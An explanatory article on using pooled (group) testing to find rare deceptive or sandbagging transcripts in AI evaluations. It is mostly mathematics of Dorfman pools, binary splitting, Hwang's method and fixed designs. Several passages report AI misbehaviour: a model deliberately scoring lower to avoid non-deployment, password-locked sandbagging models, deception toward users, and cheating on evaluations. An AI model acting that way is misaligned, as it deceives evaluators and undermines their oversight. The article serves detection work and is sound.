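# Pooled testing for rare deception and sandbagging in AI evaluations

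## What is pooled testing, and what would be tested in an AI evaluation?

Pooled testing, or group testing, is a way to find a few unusual members of a large collection by checking many of them with one test. A negative result clears the whole group. If the result is positive, the tester examines its members more closely. The method began in medicine, and researchers have since used it to find faulty sensors in networks, rare genetic conditions and altered computer files. People who evaluate AI systems face a similar problem. They have thousands of records of a model's behaviour, and a handful of them may show the model deceiving someone or hiding what it can do.

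### Dorfman's blood pools

In the early 1940s, the US Public Health Service and the Selective Service System screened every military draftee for syphilis. A laboratory analysed each man's blood sample separately, and the great majority were negative. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, suggested mixing serum from, say, five men and analysing the mixture. If none of the five carried the antigen that indicated syphilis, the mixture would not contain it either, and one analysis would clear them all. If the mixture tested positive, the laboratory would test each man individually, using blood left over from his original sample.

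Dorfman distinguished this from the sampling inspection that factories already used. A manufacturer who only wants to reject bad batches can test a sample from each and count the failures. The army wanted to find every infected man, which sampling cannot do. Pooling would save work only if infection was rare enough and examining a group took less work than examining its members separately. The second condition holds almost automatically for blood, since a mixed sample takes no more work to analyse than a single one. It is much less obvious that it holds for text, because a language model needs more compute to read a longer text.

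### The OR rule

The idealised version of Dorfman's test follows one rule: a pool is positive exactly when it contains at least one positive item. Write u = 1 for a positive item and u = 0 for a negative one. The result y of a pool of s items is then

y = u₁ OR u₂ OR … OR uₛ,

where OR is the logical "or", so that 0 OR 0 = 0 and every other combination gives 1. In particular 1 OR 1 = 1. A pool with seven positives in it gives the same result as a pool with one, and the tester learns nothing about the number. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026), in *Group Testing*, the standard survey of the mathematics, call this the noiseless model and treat it as a convenience. In a real laboratory a lot of negative blood can thin out the antigen until the test misses it (dilution). Dorfman set that worry aside in a footnote, on the ground that syphilis tests react even to very dilute antigen.

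In a small example from the same survey, a tester puts eight people into six overlapping pools. The pool of persons 1 and 2 is negative, which clears them both. Persons 3 and 5 are also each tested alone, and both are positive. The other three pools are positive too, but each contains person 3 or person 5, so they don't show whether persons 4, 6, 7 and 8 are infected. A tester who knows beforehand that exactly two people are infected can clear those four, but without that knowledge they remain unresolved.

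The design in that example is non-adaptive because the tester chooses all six pools before seeing any results. In an adaptive design, each pool may depend on earlier results. For example, the tester might begin with persons 1 to 4 and split that group only if it tests positive. Dorfman's method of retesting is a simple adaptive design with two rounds. More rounds generally allow fewer tests but take more time, whereas non-adaptive pools can all run at once. Time was a hard limit in the COVID-19 pandemic. A PCR test took four to six hours to process, and Aldridge and Ellis (2021) estimated in *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic* that many laboratories could fit only two rounds into a day.

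### Three different questions

A tester can want three different things from the same pools, and the number of tests depends heavily on which.

*Detection* means learning whether there are any positives. Testing a single tube that contains one drop of blood from each of the eight people shows whether any of them is infected.

*Identification* means learning exactly which items are positive. For the eight people, the right answer is "3 and 5", and a list that leaves out person 5 or adds person 6 is wrong.

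*Estimation* means learning how common positives are, without necessarily identifying any of them. Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 people at random into 100 pools of ten, and 90 pools come back negative. If each person is infected independently with probability p, a pool of ten is negative with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives p ≈ 1.05%, or about ten or eleven infected people. Biologists estimate disease in insects in much the same way, by placing a group of possibly infected insects on a plant and waiting to see whether the plant falls ill. Aldridge and Ellis call this use of pooled testing surveillance, as opposed to case identification. The calculation assumes that infections are independent. Ten positive pools of ten contain between 10 and 100 infected people, and if infected people tend to share a pool, the true number can be well above eleven.

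With a perfect test, testing one pool of all the items is enough to detect whether any are positive, however large the collection, and no design can use fewer tests. The classical theorems therefore concern identification, which means finding which items are positive. Aldridge and colleagues state the central problem of the field as how many tests are needed to discover the positive items accurately, given the number of items and the number of positives. They treat estimation as a separate topic, which often requires far fewer tests. So a theorem that one design needs fewer tests than another is normally about identification and does not carry over to detection. For detection, a better design can save tests only if the test makes mistakes or the pool size is limited, and both are true of a language model reading text.

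### Transcripts and judges

In an AI evaluation, the counterpart of a blood sample is a transcript, the full record of one run of a model on one evaluation task. It contains the instructions, the model's replies, its calls to tools such as a web browser or code interpreter, the tools' output, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Evaluators produce far more transcripts than people can read. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* mentions thousands from the institute's own tests of AI agents, and warns that average pass rates, the usual way of reporting results, hide much of what happened in the runs. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2025), found it infeasible to review every transcript manually when it looked for models that had cheated on its evaluations.

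Both bodies therefore use judges, which are language models asked whether a transcript shows a given behaviour. Meridian Labs describes the simplest form in its documentation for Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this work. It is a prompt with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model seems to have solved the task in a way its user did not intend. Like a blood test, it takes one item and returns a positive or a negative. CAISI's system instead gives the transcript to three reviewer models, along with a list of known ways to cheat, with examples, and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer gives a confidence from 1 to 10 for any cheating it reports. CAISI counted a detection when the average was at least 5, so the final result is also a positive or a negative.

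Keyword searches take fewer resources than a judge, but they miss things. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the AI Security Institute, CAISI and several other organisations, describes 1,247 transcripts from cybersecurity challenges in which some models had refused to do the work. A search for the phrases "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals, and reading by hand then found others that contained none of these phrases. If keywords cannot reliably catch an open refusal, they are unlikely to catch a lie that the model has phrased to look ordinary, so pooling should aim to reduce the number of judge runs.

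### What counts as a positive

Deception is harder to define than a syphilis infection. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology, in which deception is a deliberate attempt to hide or invent facts so that someone believes something the model itself considers false. To apply this definition, the tester has to know what the model intended and believed, and a transcript rarely establishes either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) examines a broader definition from Park and colleagues, in which deception is the systematic creation of false beliefs to achieve some end other than truth, whether or not the AI has beliefs or goals of its own. The 2026 paper describes this definition as useful for classifying risks but too coarse for explaining causes. A model may repeat a popular misconception only because the false sentence is the likelier continuation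 of the text, which is different from choosing a falsehood because it will mislead.

The behavioural definition is the workable one for searching transcripts, but it needs adjusting because "systematic" describes many runs and a judge has to give a verdict on one. A transcript therefore counts as deceptive here if the model gives somebody a false or misleading account of facts that the transcript indicates it had seen. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of 1,532 test instances across 28 professional scenarios, similarly compares the agent's observable behaviour with explicit facts about the task, which helps to distinguish deception from error.

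A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. The model's score dropped, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. A judge could spot that statement in a single transcript, but without it, a deliberately wrong answer looks just like a weaker model's mistake.

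In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, as an imperfect stand-in for a model that underperforms for strategic reasons. A model counted as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score on some task by at least 10 percentage points, and the increase had to be statistically significant over 100 samples, so no single transcript could meet the standard. Investigators without the password had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tasks, which made the item a model's performance on a whole task. They could also try elicitation, meaning prompting or training intended to bring out a model's full ability. The item is usually one transcript when testing for deception, but more often an evaluation task when testing for sandbagging.

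### Pooling transcripts and pooling tasks

An evaluator can pool finished transcripts by giving the judge ten at once and asking whether any of them shows deception. Because the runs are over, pooling cannot change what the model did, just as mixing blood samples does not infect the donors. Any mistake is therefore the judge's. The evaluator can put the same transcript into several pools or later show it to the judge alone, much as Dorfman's laboratory could retest blood it had already drawn. Checking transcripts after the runs end is what Dubois and colleagues call offline scanning, as opposed to scanning while the model is still working.

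An evaluator could instead pool tasks by putting several into one prompt for the model under evaluation. This changes what the model does. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) joined questions from seven benchmarks into multi-question prompts and gave them to 34 models. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 81.7% with one question per prompt to an average of 52.5% with two to five. On the much easier GSM8K questions, it barely changed, from 96.20% to 96.16%. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) traces such losses to the model reasoning less about each task when several unchanged tasks share a prompt. The failures concentrate on tasks that take long reasoning when posed alone, and these tasks differ from model to model.

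This is a serious problem for pooled testing, because the OR rule assumes that each item is positive or negative before it enters a pool. A finished transcript meets that condition, but a task in a crowded prompt may not. An honest model can fail there on a problem that it would solve alone, and an evaluator looking for sandbagging would see underperformance that was not intentional. A model that would deceive on a task given alone could also behave differently when nine other tasks surround it. Follow-up is less straightforward too, because the evaluator must run the model again to retest one task alone, and the new run is a new item.

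### A running example

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 transcripts of one model, from 500 scenarios with 20 runs each. The 20 runs of a scenario form a block, a known set of items whose results tend to go together. Real evaluations often have this structure. In the exercise that Dubois and colleagues use as an illustration, agents attempted each of 40 cybersecurity challenges ten times, which gave 400 runs in 40 natural blocks. Suppose further that 20 of the 10,000 transcripts are deceptive, a prevalence of 0.2%. They can lie in the collection in very different ways:

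| Arrangement | Blocks with any deceptive transcript | Deceptive transcripts in each such block |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Scattered | 20 of 500 | 1 of 20 |
| (b) Two half-blocks | 2 of 500 | 10 of 20 |
| (c) One whole block | 1 of 500 | 20 of 20 |

The scattered arrangement fits deception that is a rare accident and could happen in any scenario. The single whole block fits a model that always deceives in one particular situation, such as reporting a missed target to a manager, and never otherwise. The two half-blocks fit a model that deceives about half the time in each of two situations.

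In all three arrangements, the correct answer for detection is that there is deception, and the correct estimate of its rate is 0.2%. The arrangements differ only in which transcripts are positive, and this changes what a pool contains. If pools follow the block boundaries, a positive pool holds one deceptive transcript in the scattered case and twenty in the whole-block case. In epidemiology, Aldridge and Ellis assume independent infections for their calculations but concede that people who take a test together have often been in contact, and they add that such clustering makes pooling more efficient. The evaluator knows which scenario each of the 10,000 transcripts came from, and so knows the blocks, but does not know which of the three arrangements is true.

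## How many tests find scattered failures when each pool can depend on earlier results?

Suppose the evaluator with 10,000 transcripts knows that 20 are deceptive and considers every set of 20 equally likely. This is close to the scattered arrangement. Suppose also that the judge never makes a mistake, however many transcripts it reads at once. No real judge is that accurate, but perfect tests give a baseline. Detection then takes one test, while identification of all 20 takes at least 205, and the best adaptive methods need only slightly more.

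### The counting bound

A test has two possible results, so two tests have four possible sequences of results, three tests have eight, and T tests have 2ᵀ. Each possible set of positives must lead to its own sequence, because if two sets gave the same results, the tester could not tell which was the true one. The number of ways to choose k positives from n items is the binomial coefficient C(n,k). Identification with certainty therefore requires

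2ᵀ ≥ C(n,k), or T ≥ log₂ C(n,k).

For 20 positives among 10,000 items, C(n,k) is about 4 × 10⁶¹ and its base-2 logarithm is 204.65, so the tester needs at least 205 tests, or about ten for each deceptive transcript. This bound applies to both adaptive and non-adaptive designs, but the argument does not provide a design that reaches it.

Running even slightly fewer tests than the bound requires sharply lowers the chance of identifying every positive. Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge (2013), in *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing*, proved that the probability of naming the whole set correctly is at most 2ᵀ/C(n,k). With 200 tests instead of 205, that limit is about 4%. The earlier bound they improved on allowed up to 98%.

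Pooling saves tests only because deceptive transcripts are rare. If any subset of the 10,000 transcripts could be the deceptive ones, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possibilities and the bound would be 10,000 tests, the same as reading the transcripts one at a time.

### Dorfman's two stages

With n items in pools of size s, the first stage of Dorfman's scheme takes n/s tests. In the worst case each of the k positives is in a different pool, so the individual retests take at most ks more, and the total is at most

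n/s + ks.

Larger pools reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at s = √(n/k), where the total is 2√(nk). In the example, s is √500, or about 22.4, and the total is about 894 tests. A pool has to hold a whole number of transcripts, so the evaluator would use 455 pools of up to 22 and then at most 20 × 22 = 440 single tests, for a total of at most 895. That is less than a tenth of the 10,000 tests needed to check each transcript singly, but more than four times the counting bound.

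Dorfman calculated the average number of tests, assuming that each person was infected independently with probability p. A pool of s people needs one test, plus s more if anyone in it is infected, which averages 1/s + 1 − (1 − p)ˢ tests per person. At a prevalence of 1%, the best pool size is 11 and the scheme needs about 20 tests per 100 people. At 15% it needs 72, and at 30% it needs 99, so pooling saves almost nothing. At the 0.2% of the running example, the best pool size is 23, which takes about 885 tests on average for 10,000 items. This is slightly below the worst case because two positives sometimes fall into the same pool.

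If the first 21 members of a positive pool of 22 are negative, the last must be positive, but Dorfman's scheme still tests it. Sterrett suggested a larger improvement in 1957. Members of a positive pool are tested one at a time only until the first positive, and the rest are then tested together. When positives are rare, the rest are probably all negative, and one test clears them.

### Binary splitting

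Sobel and Groll (1959), in *Group Testing to Eliminate Efficiently All Defectives in a Binomial Sample*, went further and split positive pools repeatedly. Each step halves the search area by testing half of a set that contains at least one positive. If that half is positive, the tester continues with it. If it is negative, the tester has cleared it and knows, without another test, that the other half contains a positive.

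In this example, an evaluator has 16 transcripts, numbered 1 to 16. Numbers 6 and 11 are deceptive, but the evaluator does not know which ones are deceptive or how many there are.

| Test | Pool | Result | What the evaluator now knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | positive | there is at least one positive |
| 2 | 1–8 | positive | at least one is in 1–8 |
| 3 | 1–4 | negative | 1–4 are clear, so one is in 5–8 |
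| 4 | 5–6 | positive | one is in 5–6 |
| 5 | 5 | negative | 5 is clear, so 6 is positive |
| 6 | 7–16 | positive | there is another positive |
| 7 | 7–11 | positive | at least one is in 7–11 |
| 8 | 7–9 | negative | 7–9 are clear, so one is in 10–11 |
| 9 | 10 | negative | 10 is clear, so 11 is positive |
| 10 | 12–16 | negative | there are no more |

The evaluator never tests transcript 6 or 11 alone, and finishes in ten tests instead of 16. There are 120 possible pairs among 16 items, so the counting bound for two positives is seven tests. Some of the difference arises because the evaluator didn't know in advance that there were two.

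Baldassini and colleagues show that if a set of b items contains a positive, at most ⌈log₂ b⌉ tests are needed to find the lowest-numbered one, where the brackets mean rounding up. The same tests clear every item with a lower number. For 10,000 transcripts this is 14 tests, since 2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Each round begins with one test to check whether any positives remain, so finding 20 positives takes at most 20 × 15 = 300 tests, and a final negative test on the remainder brings the total to 301. Ahn, Chen and Özgür (2021), in *Adaptive Group Testing on Networks with Community Structure*, state the general bound for k positives among n items as k⌈log₂ n⌉ + k + 1. An evaluator who knows that there are exactly 20 positives can skip the checks between rounds and needs at most 280 tests.

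### Hwang's method, and why the early tests are wasted

Binary splitting still needs up to 96 more tests than the counting bound. Most of the waste is at the start of each round. With 20 positives scattered over 10,000 transcripts, the chance that a pool of 5,000 contains none is about one in a million, so the evaluator can be almost certain of the result before running the test. The next pool, of 2,500, is negative about 0.3% of the time, and the one after that, of 1,250, about 7% of the time.

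Information theory puts a number on this. If a test is negative with probability x, it yields on average

h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of one bit at x = ½, when the two results are equally likely, and falls towards zero as either result becomes certain. The pool of 5,000 yields about 0.00002 bits. Testing a single transcript is wasteful for the opposite reason, since the result is negative 99.8% of the time and yields about 0.02 bits. Ten thousand such tests gather roughly 208 bits between them, which is about what the counting bound asks for, at a cost of 10,000 tests.

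Hwang's generalized binary splitting, published in 1972, starts each search with a pool that has roughly an even chance of being positive. In the example the ideal size is about 341. Hwang used powers of two so that every later halving is exact, and the rule gives 256, for which the chance of a positive is about 40%. The procedure is then:

1. Test 256 transcripts. If the result is negative, set them all aside as clear and take another 256.
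2. If the result is positive, find one deceptive transcript by binary splitting, which takes eight more tests.
3. Return the transcripts whose status is still unknown to the rest, update the numbers of items and positives that remain, choose a new pool size and start again.

Hwang proved that this takes at most log₂ C(n,k) + k tests, which in the example is 204.65 + 20, or about 225. Keeping the pool size at 256 throughout allows a rough check. Each of the 20 positives takes nine tests, one for the pool and eight for the search, for a total of 180. Every full negative pool clears 256 transcripts, so there can be at most 39 negative pools, including a smaller one at the end, which brings the total to at most 219. *Rates of adaptive group testing in the linear regime* (2019) analyses this simpler fixed-size version and finds that, with a well-chosen pool size, it gains more than 0.9 bits per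 test whenever fewer than half of the items are positive.

Dorfman's best pool had only 22 members, far fewer than the most informative size, and a test on it yields about a quarter of a bit. The pool has to be small because Dorfman's tester must check every member after a positive result. A positive pool of 341 would require 341 more tests, whereas halving requires eight or nine. Choosing pools so that each test has an even chance of either result is therefore a good rule only when the follow-up is also efficient.

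Hwang's method leaves little room for improvement. Baldassini and colleagues adjusted the pool sizes to reduce the excess over the counting bound from k tests to less than k/2, and Aldridge and colleagues credit Allemann with reducing it to about 0.255k plus smaller terms. For 20 positives, these improvements amount to about ten and fifteen tests. *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds* (2026) studies a more flexible test, which is positive only if the pool contains at least a chosen number of positives. It leaves out adaptive designs because ordinary pooling already comes so close to the counting bound when the collection is large.

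### When pooling stops helping

All of these savings shrink as positives become more common. *Nested Group Testing Procedures for Screening* (Malinovsky and Albert, 2021) computes the average number of tests per 100 items when each item is positive independently with the same probability. It compares procedures including Dorfman's scheme without the redundant last test, Sterrett's method, and the best possible nested procedure. In a nested procedure, the pool tested after a positive result is always part of the positive pool. The last column is the average-case version of the counting bound.

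| Prevalence | Dorfman, improved | Sterrett | Best nested | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.5 | 15.2 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| 5% | 41.8 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 28.6 |
| 10% | 57.6 | 52.3 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| 20% | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| 30% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| 38% | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 95.8 |

At a 1% failure rate, the best procedure needs less than half as many tests as Dorfman's. By 20%, the procedures differ by only a few tests, and at 38% none of them is worth using instead of individual testing.

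Ungar proved in 1960 that once prevalence reaches (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2%, no pooling procedure needs fewer tests on average than testing items one at a time. The threshold comes from the smallest case, two items tested together, which *Revisiting nested group testing procedures* (2016) sets out. Each item is positive with probability p and negative with probability q = 1 − p.

- With probability q² both are negative, and one test is enough.
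- Otherwise, test the first item alone. With probability pq it is negative, so the other must be positive, and two tests are enough.
- With probability p the first item is positive. The pool result then gives no information about the other item, which needs a third test.

The average number of tests is q² + 2pq + 3p, or 3 − q − q². Testing the two items separately always takes two tests, so pooling takes fewer on average only if q + q² is greater than 1, which means q above 0.618 and p below 0.382. Ungar showed that larger pools and cleverer follow-ups do not change this threshold.

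At 38%, the counting bound is 95.8 tests per 100 items, which would allow a small saving. Pooling cannot achieve it because a pooled test can only check whether a set contains a positive, while the bound allows any yes-or-no question. Below the threshold, pooling always helps, but nobody knows the best procedure in general. According to *The Optimality of a Nested Generalized Pairwise Group Testing Procedure* (Malinovsky and Skorniakov, 2025), testing in pairs is the best nested procedure between about 29% and 38%, but whether a non-nested procedure could beat it remains open. Dorfman's original version stops saving tests at about 31% because of the redundant last test.

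A similar limit applies when a tester wants a guaranteed maximum number of tests rather than a low average. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that no method beats testing items one by one when at least 36.9% of them are positive. The true limit may be one third, but that was still a conjecture in May 2026.

Deception in 0.2% of transcripts is far below all of these thresholds, but an evaluator could still reach them by asking a vague question. If the judge is asked to look for "anything misleading" and 40% of transcripts qualify, pooling cannot help find them all, though it could still help estimate how common they are. *Modelling the Utility of Group Testing for Public Health Surveillance* (2021) points out that Ungar's theorem assumes the tester must classify everyone perfectly. In the paper's surveillance model, which drops that requirement, pooling people in pairs at a prevalence of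 38.2% had a lower expected cost than using the same number of tests on every second person.

### Not knowing how many there are

An evaluator looking for deception will not normally know that there are 20 cases. Binary splitting does not need this number, because it continues until the remainder tests negative and runs more tests when there are more positives. The other methods use the number of cases to choose the pool size. Malinovsky and Albert note that all the procedures in their comparison require the prevalence.

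Misjudging the number of positives doesn't cause classification errors as long as the tester keeps going until every item is classified. It only adds tests, and often not many. If the evaluator guesses 5 positives when there are 20, Dorfman's formula gives pools of 45, and the worst case rises from 895 tests to 1,123. A guess of 80 gives pools of 11 and a worst case of 1,130. Being wrong by a factor of four in either direction therefore adds about a quarter to the worst case.

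For the fixed-size version of Hwang's method, a guess of 5 positives gives pools of 1,024 and at most 230 tests, hardly more than the 219 with the right number. A guess of 80 gives pools of 64 and up to 296 tests. Guessing too low is therefore safer, because one extra halving per positive takes fewer tests than a long run of small negative pools. A tester can also revise the estimate while testing, and Sobel and Groll proposed a Bayesian way to do this in 1966.

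Hwang's method also suits an evaluator who may have to stop early, because it finds the positives one after another at a fairly steady rate. *On the All-Or-Nothing Behavior of Bernoulli Group Testing* (2020) observes that a tester who stops halfway has already found about half of them. In the example, that would be around ten deceptive transcripts after 110 tests. An evaluator who wants only one confirmed case to read can find it in at most 15 tests with binary splitting.

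Binary splitting keeps the number of tests this low but can take 301 rounds, compared with two for Dorfman's method. Aldridge and colleagues describe a compromise in which the tester divides the items into k equal groups and applies binary splitting to each. With 20 groups of 500 transcripts, the total is at most 220 tests and the tester can work on the groups in parallel, but a group that contains three deceptive transcripts may still need 31 tests in a row.

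## How many tests are needed when every pool is fixed in advance?

If the evaluator fixes all the pools in advance, the judge can work on them in parallel, in one round instead of the hundreds that binary splitting can take. The evaluator can also preregister the list of pools by publishing it before anyone has seen a result, so that nobody can suspect the pools were chosen to suit the findings. The drawback is that the evaluator can't follow up a positive pool with further tests of its members. The pools therefore have to overlap, so that their combined results show which items are positive.

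### Decoding a small matrix by hand

A test matrix records a fixed design. It has one row for each pool and one column for each item, with a 1 where the item is in the pool and a 0 where it is not. Aldridge and colleagues use this example, with seven items and five pools:

| Pool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | negative |
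| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | positive |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | positive |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | positive |

The simplest decoding method is COMP (combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit), named after a related algorithm in signal processing. It clears every item that appears in a negative pool and marks all the others positive. Pool A clears items 1, 3 and 6, and pool C clears item 5, so COMP marks items 2, 4 and 7 positive.

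DD, short for "definite defectives", adds a second step. With the cleared items removed, pool D contains only item 2 and pool E only item 4, so both items must be positive. Item 7 appears only in pool B, whose positive result is already explained by items 2 and 4. DD declares item 7 negative because positives are rare and no result requires another one.

With a perfect test, the only errors COMP can make are false alarms, and the only errors DD can make are missed positives. Item 7 is masked, meaning that every pool containing it also contains some other item that is positive. The five results would be the same whether or not item 7 was positive, so no decoding method could settle it for certain. Most of the limits on fixed designs come from masked items.

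### Random pools

For thousands of items, designers usually fill in the matrix at random. In a Bernoulli design, each item joins each pool independently with the same probability. For COMP and DD, the best probability is about 1/k, so in the running example an average pool holds 500 of the 10,000 transcripts.

In a near-constant design, each item instead goes into a fixed number of pools, L, chosen at random. (The design is only "near" constant because the standard analysis allows the same pool to be chosen twice for an item.) The best choice is L = (ln 2)T/k for T tests, which gives pools of about 347 transcripts and makes roughly half the pools positive. This design prevents any item from landing in very few pools by chance, and it reduces the number of tests by about 23% for both COMP and DD.

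Aldridge and colleagues point out another advantage of random pools. If the tester assigns items to columns at random, every set of k positives has the same chance of being correctly identified. The counts below therefore apply whether the positives are one whole deceptive block or 20 scattered transcripts, although a design built around the blocks may need fewer tests.

### What COMP and DD need

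Suppose half the pools are positive. COMP fails to clear a negative transcript only if all L of its pools are positive, which happens with probability of about 1/2ᴸ. Among 10,000 transcripts, this produces about 10,000/2ᴸ false alarms. That number falls below one when L exceeds log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, which takes about 383 tests.

DD can tolerate some uncleared negatives as long as they are few compared with the positives. This requires L to exceed only log₂(n/k), or about 9, which takes 259 tests. DD also needs each positive to appear in at least one pool without any other positive, because otherwise it is masked. Each positive is masked with a probability of about 1/2ᴸ, so L must exceed log₂ k, or about 4.3, to keep all k from being masked. In the running example, the first condition is stricter, so meeting it also meets the second.

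The formulas for the two designs are as follows. They describe very large collections, and the counts for the running example are guides only.

| Design | COMP | DD, for k up to √n |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | e k ln n ≈ 501 | e k ln(n/k) ≈ 338 |
| Near-constant | k log₂ n / ln 2 ≈ 383 | k log₂(n/k) / ln 2 ≈ 259 |

A rough calculation for 10,000 transcripts shows how far off the guides can be. With 383 tests in a near-constant design, COMP still raises about one false alarm on average and identifies exactly the right set only about a third of the time, while DD is almost always exactly right. With 259 tests, about 20 negatives remain uncleared, and they share so many positive pools with the 20 deceptive transcripts that DD confirms only about 14 of them. An evaluator should simulate a design at its real size before relying on it.

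### Where fixed designs fall behind

COMP and DD are simple methods, and a cleverer one might need fewer tests. Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Group Testing*, found the best that any fixed design can do when the number of positives grows like nᵃ, for some a between 0 and 1. The number of tests is the larger of

k log₂(n/k) and k log₂ k / ln 2.

The first expression is the counting bound for a very large collection, so it applies to adaptive designs too. The second is the number of tests needed to keep positives from being masked, and it applies only to fixed designs. The two are equal when a = ln 2/(1 + ln 2), or about 0.41. Up to this value, a fixed design can match the best adaptive one if the tester accepts a probability of error that approaches zero without reaching it. Above it, fixed designs need more tests, and the gap widens as a increases. An adaptive tester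 avoids masking by retesting a doubtful item without the positives that mask it.

The running example has 20 positives in 10,000, and 20 is about 10,000 to the power 0.33. This is below the threshold of about 43 positives, so a fixed design should need no more tests than an adaptive one. This is also only a guide, because the first expression leaves out terms that matter at this size. It gives 179 tests, fewer than the 205 that the exact counting bound requires. With 100 positives, which is above the threshold, the expressions give 664 tests for an adaptive design and 959 for a fixed one, or 44% more.

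Coja-Oghlan and colleagues also constructed a matrix and a reasonably fast decoding method that reach this limit. The method divides items and pools into compartments arranged in a ring, then decodes the compartments in turn, using the results from earlier ones. As of May 2026, Aldridge and colleagues knew of no one who had tried it in practice.

Two rounds are enough to close the gap. *Optimal Adaptive Group Testing* (Hahn-Klimroth and Loick, 2019) gives a procedure whose first round uses about as many tests as the counting bound and produces a list of likely positives with few mistakes. In the second round, the tester tests each listed item individually and, at the same time, runs COMP on the remaining items to find the few positives the list missed. For a large collection, the second round adds very little to the total number of tests.

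A simpler two-round method is probably more useful to an evaluator. The first round uses overlapping pools and clears items as COMP does, and the second tests every uncleared item alone. If each item is in L pools of s items and the prevalence is p, Aldridge and colleagues give the average total as approximately

n × [L/s + p + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)ˢ⁻¹)ᴸ].

The terms in the bracket stand for the pools, the positives that need an individual test, and the negatives that need one because all their pools were positive. Dorfman's scheme is the case L = 1, which takes about 885 tests in the running example. With L = 8 and s = 350, the evaluator tests 229 pools and then about 61 individual transcripts. The total of about 290 tests is roughly a third of Dorfman's, in the same number of rounds, and the scheme makes no errors if the judge is perfect.

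### Choosing the pools without knowing how many positives there are

With a fixed design, the evaluator has to guess k, the number of positives, before testing starts, and a bad guess does more harm than in adaptive testing. If the evaluator uses a Bernoulli design and guesses 5 positives when there are 20, the average pool holds 2,000 transcripts and only about 1% of pools are negative. COMP then needs nearly eight times as many tests as it would with a correct guess to reach the same accuracy. A guess of 80 gives an average pool of 125 and requires a little under twice as many tests. Guessing too high is therefore safer here, unlike with Hwang's adaptive method, where guessing too low was safer.

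Running out of tests is also worse with fixed pools than with Hwang's method, which finds positives steadily. For random designs in which half the pools are positive, Aldridge and colleagues report that some decoding method can find nearly all the positives in a very large collection with even slightly more than k log₂(n/k) tests, but that no method can find more than a negligible share of them with slightly fewer.

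A small first round of tests can supply the guess. Damaschke and Muhammad proposed testing random pools that double in size, from one item up to nearly the whole collection. Small pools will mostly be negative and large ones positive, and the size of the largest negative pool gives a rough estimate of the number of positives. For 10,000 transcripts, this takes about 14 tests. The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, which is the safer error for the design that follows.

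### The price of certainty

So far, the tester has accepted a small chance of error. COMP is guaranteed to succeed for any 20 positives only if, whichever 20 items are positive, every negative item is in at least one pool that contains none of them. The number of tests this requires grows roughly with k² rather than k. Aldridge and colleagues cite a lower bound that gives 381 tests for k = 20. At 107 positives the same bound reaches 10,000, so a fixed design with this guarantee is no better than testing every transcript individually.

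Known constructions need more tests than the lower bound. Kautz and Singleton built one from error-correcting codes. In a version for the running example, each transcript corresponds to a different polynomial of degree at most two, modulo 41, which allows for 68,921 transcripts. The evaluator computes the polynomial's value at each of 41 points and puts the transcript in the pool for that point and value, which requires 41 × 41 = 1,681 pools. Two different polynomials agree at no more than two points, so two transcripts share at most two pools. Twenty positives can therefore appear in at most 40 of a negative transcript's 41 pools, and at least one pool with no positives remains to show that the transcript is negative.

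With a random near-constant design, COMP needs only about 575 tests to reduce the expected number of false alarms to 0.01. The extra thousand or so tests protect against a bad random draw of the matrix, or against someone who has seen the matrix and places the positives where they are hardest to find. An evaluator who draws the pools at random after the transcripts exist has little need for that protection.

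### When prevalence stays constant

The results on nᵃ assume that positives become a smaller share of the collection as it grows. If each item's probability of being positive instead stays the same as the collection grows, individual testing is optimal for exact identification with a fixed design. Aldridge proved this in 2019 by showing that with fewer than n tests, the probability of error stays above some positive constant for every n. Bay, Price and Scarlett later showed that if the number of tests is below n by any fixed percentage, the probability of error approaches one as n grows.

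The proof shows that some item is likely to be masked. Suppose that 10% of items are positive and one item is in two pools, each with ten others. Each pool contains another positive with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The item is masked if both do, which has a probability of at least 0.65², or 42%, because any overlap between the pools raises it. Putting the item in more pools or making its pools smaller would lower this chance, but with fewer pools than items, the tester cannot do enough of this for every item. At least one item's chance of being masked therefore does not shrink as the collection grows, and the tester can only guess whether a masked item is positive.

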